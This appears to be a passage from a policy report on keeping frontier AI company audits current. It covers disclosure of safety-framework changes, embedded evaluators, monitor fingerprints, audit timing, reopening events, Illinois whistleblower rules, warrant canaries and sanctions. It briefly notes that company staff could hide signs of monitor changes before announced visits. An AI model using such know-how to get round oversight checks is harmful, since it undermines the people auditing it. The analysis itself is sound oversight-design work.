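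A company can disclose a change without making it easy to find. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had removed the promise. The company's main version history didn't mention the removal, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy sets capability thresholds for ASL-4. Inspectors should therefore ask for the full old and new texts and compare them, because a summary of changes can omit important ones.

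Inspectors who work inside the company all year are more likely to notice a change that nobody reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the argument is sound because companies use models internally long before release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, which an annual visit can do only briefly.

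The company could automatically send inspectors a digital fingerprint of its monitor settings every night, like the ones proposed for checking secret computing work. If the fingerprint changes and the company hasn't reported a change, the inspectors know which day to ask about.

### How long a change would go unnoticed

Suppose a company has a 3 percent chance each month of a change large enough to undermine its audit conclusion. The chance of at least one such change is about 9 percent within three months and about 31 percent within a year (1 − 0.97¹²). If inspectors audited every company once a year and always found the changes, about 16 percent of their conclusions would be out of date at any moment. With quarterly audits, about 4 percent would be.

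If inspectors come every 1 June, they find a lasting change after six months on average and twelve at most. If they come at random times that average one visit a year, the average delay rises to twelve months, because random visits sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps, and a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. About 14 percent of changes would go unnoticed for more than two years under the random schedule.

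However, the six-month figure assumes that the change is still visible on 1 June, and staff who know the date of a visit can remove signs of it beforehand. Random visits prevent this, provided the company really doesn't know the date and has to let the inspectors in promptly. Staff could close many alerts if inspectors were kept at reception for an hour.

It is better to keep the annual audit and add unannounced visits, averaging two a year, than to replace it with one visit on a random day in each calendar year. With the added visits, inspectors would find an ordinary lasting change after about three and a half months on average, and one that the company hides from the annual audit after six. With a single random visit each year, they would find a lasting change after seven months on average, and a company visited in February would know that no other visit could come until January.

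Visits are a poor way to catch short lapses. If a monitor is off for one month and the lapse leaves no trace, random visits averaging one a year have about an 8 percent chance of falling within that month. Finding that kind of lapse takes automatic records or an employee who speaks up.

### Events that should reopen an audit

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists changes that call for testing a model again. They include major updates, new tools such as web search, and training for a specialised field. They also include advances elsewhere, such as a new way for users to get round safeguards. A company can't be expected to report all of these outside advances, so the inspectors have to watch for them.

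An audit of the whole company needs a longer list, and the inspectors should agree it with the company before they begin. It might look like this:

| Event | The company's deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New class of model, for instance one trained with three times the computing power of any the audit covered | 10 working days before anyone outside the testing team uses it | The conclusion excludes the model until inspectors have reviewed its tests |
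| Major new tool, wider permissions for agents, or a removed safeguard | Before the change takes effect | The affected part lapses after 30 days unless inspectors have tested it again |
| Changed safety framework | Old and new texts within 4 working days | The inspectors mark their report as applying to the old version and review any weaker promise within 30 days |
| New controlling owner, chief executive or board majority | 4 working days after the deal or appointment | Conclusions on governance and independence lapse after 60 days unless inspectors renew them |
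| Defence contract with a right to override the company's decisions | 4 working days after signing | Inspectors immediately withdraw any finding that the company is free of military control |
| Serious safety or security incident | 72 hours after discovery | Within 30 days, inspectors publish whether their conclusion still holds |
| Refused record | 10 working days to hand it over or justify the refusal | Inspectors disclose the refusal and withdraw any conclusion that depended on the record |

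If the company misses a deadline, the inspectors should suspend the affected conclusion and say why.

Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to assume that missing evidence is unfavorable when a company withholds a record without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow in some form. That seems right if managers just prefer not to share the minutes of a meeting. But if a government forbids the company to hand over a contract, auditors should still treat it only as missing evidence, like Rowan's classified contracts.

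Gradual changes need a rule that compares each release with what the inspectors saw, rather than with the previous release. In the earlier example, a company began with 20 days of testing and cut the time by 10 percent with each release. Comparing each release with the one before would never show a cut larger than 10 percent. A rule that reopens the audit when testing falls at least 20 percent below the original 20 days would take effect at the fourth release, when testing is down to less than 15 days.

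The list shouldn't be so long that the audit is always open. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting. A company that has to stop for every small update will soon argue that nothing is material. A reasonable test is whether the change could have altered a conclusion if the inspectors had known about it at the time.

### Staff reports under the Illinois Act

Under the Illinois Act, employees can report concerns between annual audits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the staff protections begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits. It also says these protections go beyond California's and that New York's law has none.

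The Illinois General Assembly requires each large developer to set up an internal process for anonymous reports from "covered" employees, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

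Suppose the auditors finish in January, and in February a tester reports that managers are approving releases without the promised tests. The tester should hear back within a month. The directors should know within about three months, and would then find it hard to claim that nobody had told them. Without the report, people outside the team might not find out until the next audit, eleven months later.

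An internal report does not by itself reach anyone outside the company. Covered employees can also go to the attorney general, including through the Workplace Rights Hotline, the state's emergency management agency or a federal authority. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them, but the outside auditor is not listed among the recipients this protection covers. A separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act bars retaliation for disclosing a violation of the AI law in good faith. It does not specify a recipient, so it may cover a conversation with an auditor, but relying on it would be risky for an employee until a court has confirmed that. A developer could remove the doubt by promising in writing to treat the auditor as a protected recipient.

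The AI law's fines of up to $3 million also don't cover retaliation, so a dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the Whistleblower Act.

The staff channels would help least with military control. A contracts lawyer who sees a clause letting a general postpone releases is probably not a covered employee. Even a safety researcher who reported the clause might not be protected, because accepting such a clause doesn't in itself break the Act and the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

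Between audits, developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and update their ownership filing after a material change. These filings don't reopen the audit, but an inspector should still ask for copies.

### Secret orders and warrant canaries

The law may prevent a company from reporting some changes. In the United States, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records and forbid the company to disclose the demand. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret because a defence agency considers publication dangerous, which gives the military some control over what a company discloses.

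A warrant canary is a statement a company regularly publishes to say that it has not received a particular kind of order. If it receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and readers are supposed to infer that the order has come. An AI developer might publish this on the first day of every month: "No armed force or defence ministry has ordered us to change, delay or withhold a model."

The legal theory is that a government may forbid a company to talk about an order but can't easily force it to keep publishing something false. American free-speech law partly supports this, but no court ruling seems to settle it. A judge could decide that stopping the statement is itself a disclosure, since stopping it is meant to tell readers about the order. Congress lets companies publish the number of national-security requests they receive only in ranges that start at zero, so that the figure doesn't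 reveal whether there were any. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the government's refusal to let Twitter publish more exact numbers. Australia went further in 2015 and made it an offence to reveal the existence or non-existence of one type of warrant for journalists' data.

Canaries are also hard to interpret. Reddit left its canary out of a report it published in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. A canary can also disappear because lawyers became nervous or an employee forgot to renew it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, helped run a website that tracked canaries but gave it up after about a year, partly because it was hard to tell what a change meant.

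When a programme is secret, the executive who signs the statement may not have the clearance to know that it is false. The signatory should therefore list in the statement whom they asked, and inspectors should check whether that included staff who hold clearances. A canary also does not work if the government can force companies to lie, or if the company is willing to cooperate with the government.

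If a canary disappears, the inspectors should suspend their conclusion about independence and ask for a colleague with security clearance to investigate, rather than announce that the military has taken control. An independence finding that lapses every three months unless the company signs a new declaration might work better. A lapse would be a weaker signal than a missing canary because it could have many innocent causes, but that would also make it harder for a government to call it a coded message.

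### Sanctions after a change

Withdrawing the finding is the only sanction inspectors can impose by themselves, and they can do it within a day. Withdrawal hurts the company only if somebody relies on the finding. Customers, insurers and lenders can make it matter by requiring a current audit in their contracts.

Publicity is also quick, but its effect depends on whether people pay attention. A public authority can attract more attention than an auditor. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a lawsuit can also make public documents that a company would have redacted from an audit report.

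Small fines are a weak deterrent. In Illinois, failing to file an ownership statement or to correct false information in one can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for any company that has to file. Fines for broken safety promises are higher but still limited. If releasing a model three weeks early were worth $15 million to a developer, and skipping the tests risked a $3 million fine, the developer would gain $12 million even if it were certain to be caught.

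Losing contracts can cost a developer far more than that. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. This could work well for safety and security. It could backfire for independence, because a defence ministry is unlikely to cancel a contract on the grounds that it has too much power over the supplier. The Pentagon also pressured Anthropic by threatening its business, so it would be unwise to give the Pentagon another reason to make such threats. Civilian customers are better placed to cancel contracts over a lack of independence.

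The most effective sanction for a dangerous model is to suspend its release or its internal use. Under ARI's plan, senior federal officials could order this immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI says the Trump administration already prevents releases regularly, on unspecified criteria, and written rules would improve on that. But whoever can stop a company's releases can also control the company. If the defence ministry held this power, or could tell the responsible official when to use it, inspectors would have to treat its use as evidence of military control.

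Any of these sanctions could discourage companies from reporting changes. If a developer loses its finding the day it reports a new contract but loses nothing by keeping quiet, it has a good reason not to report. So concealment should be penalised much more heavily than the change itself. ARI's plan would penalise knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure alone. The inspectors may still have to withdraw a finding that is no longer true, but they can say that the company told them promptly.

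### Cost, capture and secrecy

Gomez and colleagues accept that frequent audits keep the results relevant but create friction for the people developing the models. An engineer who spends every Friday answering inspectors' questions has less time to fix the problems they found. Most of the burden comes from repeating the full audit, though, which is rarely necessary. If a full audit takes 600 inspector-days, four a year would take 2,400. One full audit, three follow-ups of 40 inspector-days each and two unannounced visits of 20 each would take 760, which is 27 percent more than the annual audit alone. Automatic records would add a lot of work at the start and probably a little afterwards.

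The worry about capture is more serious. Inspectors who work alongside the same engineers for two years will start to see things their way, and may hope to join the company. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. ARI's plan copies this kind of standing supervision, but would rotate the examiners and place restrictions on their taking jobs at the companies they examine. If a team of six replaced two members a year, nobody would stay more than three years, and four members would always know the company already. Unannounced visits by a different organisation would also show whether the resident team had become too trusting.

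A small resident team can also be overwhelmed without being captured. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He thinks a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about a full audit of the company, but six people could still follow up the events on a short list if somebody else did the annual audit.

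The objection about secrets is strongest against having inspectors permanently present. Inspectors could run their tests in a secure environment that prevents leaks. Brundage and colleagues add that the environment should also stop the company from watching the tests, so that it can't use what it sees to prepare its models for the next round. One such environment has been through trials with Anthropic and the British institute, but only on small AI systems that weren't in real use. Until it works on larger ones, inspectors could limit most routine checks to fingerprints, dates and counts, and ask to see sensitive material only when one of those changes without an explanation.
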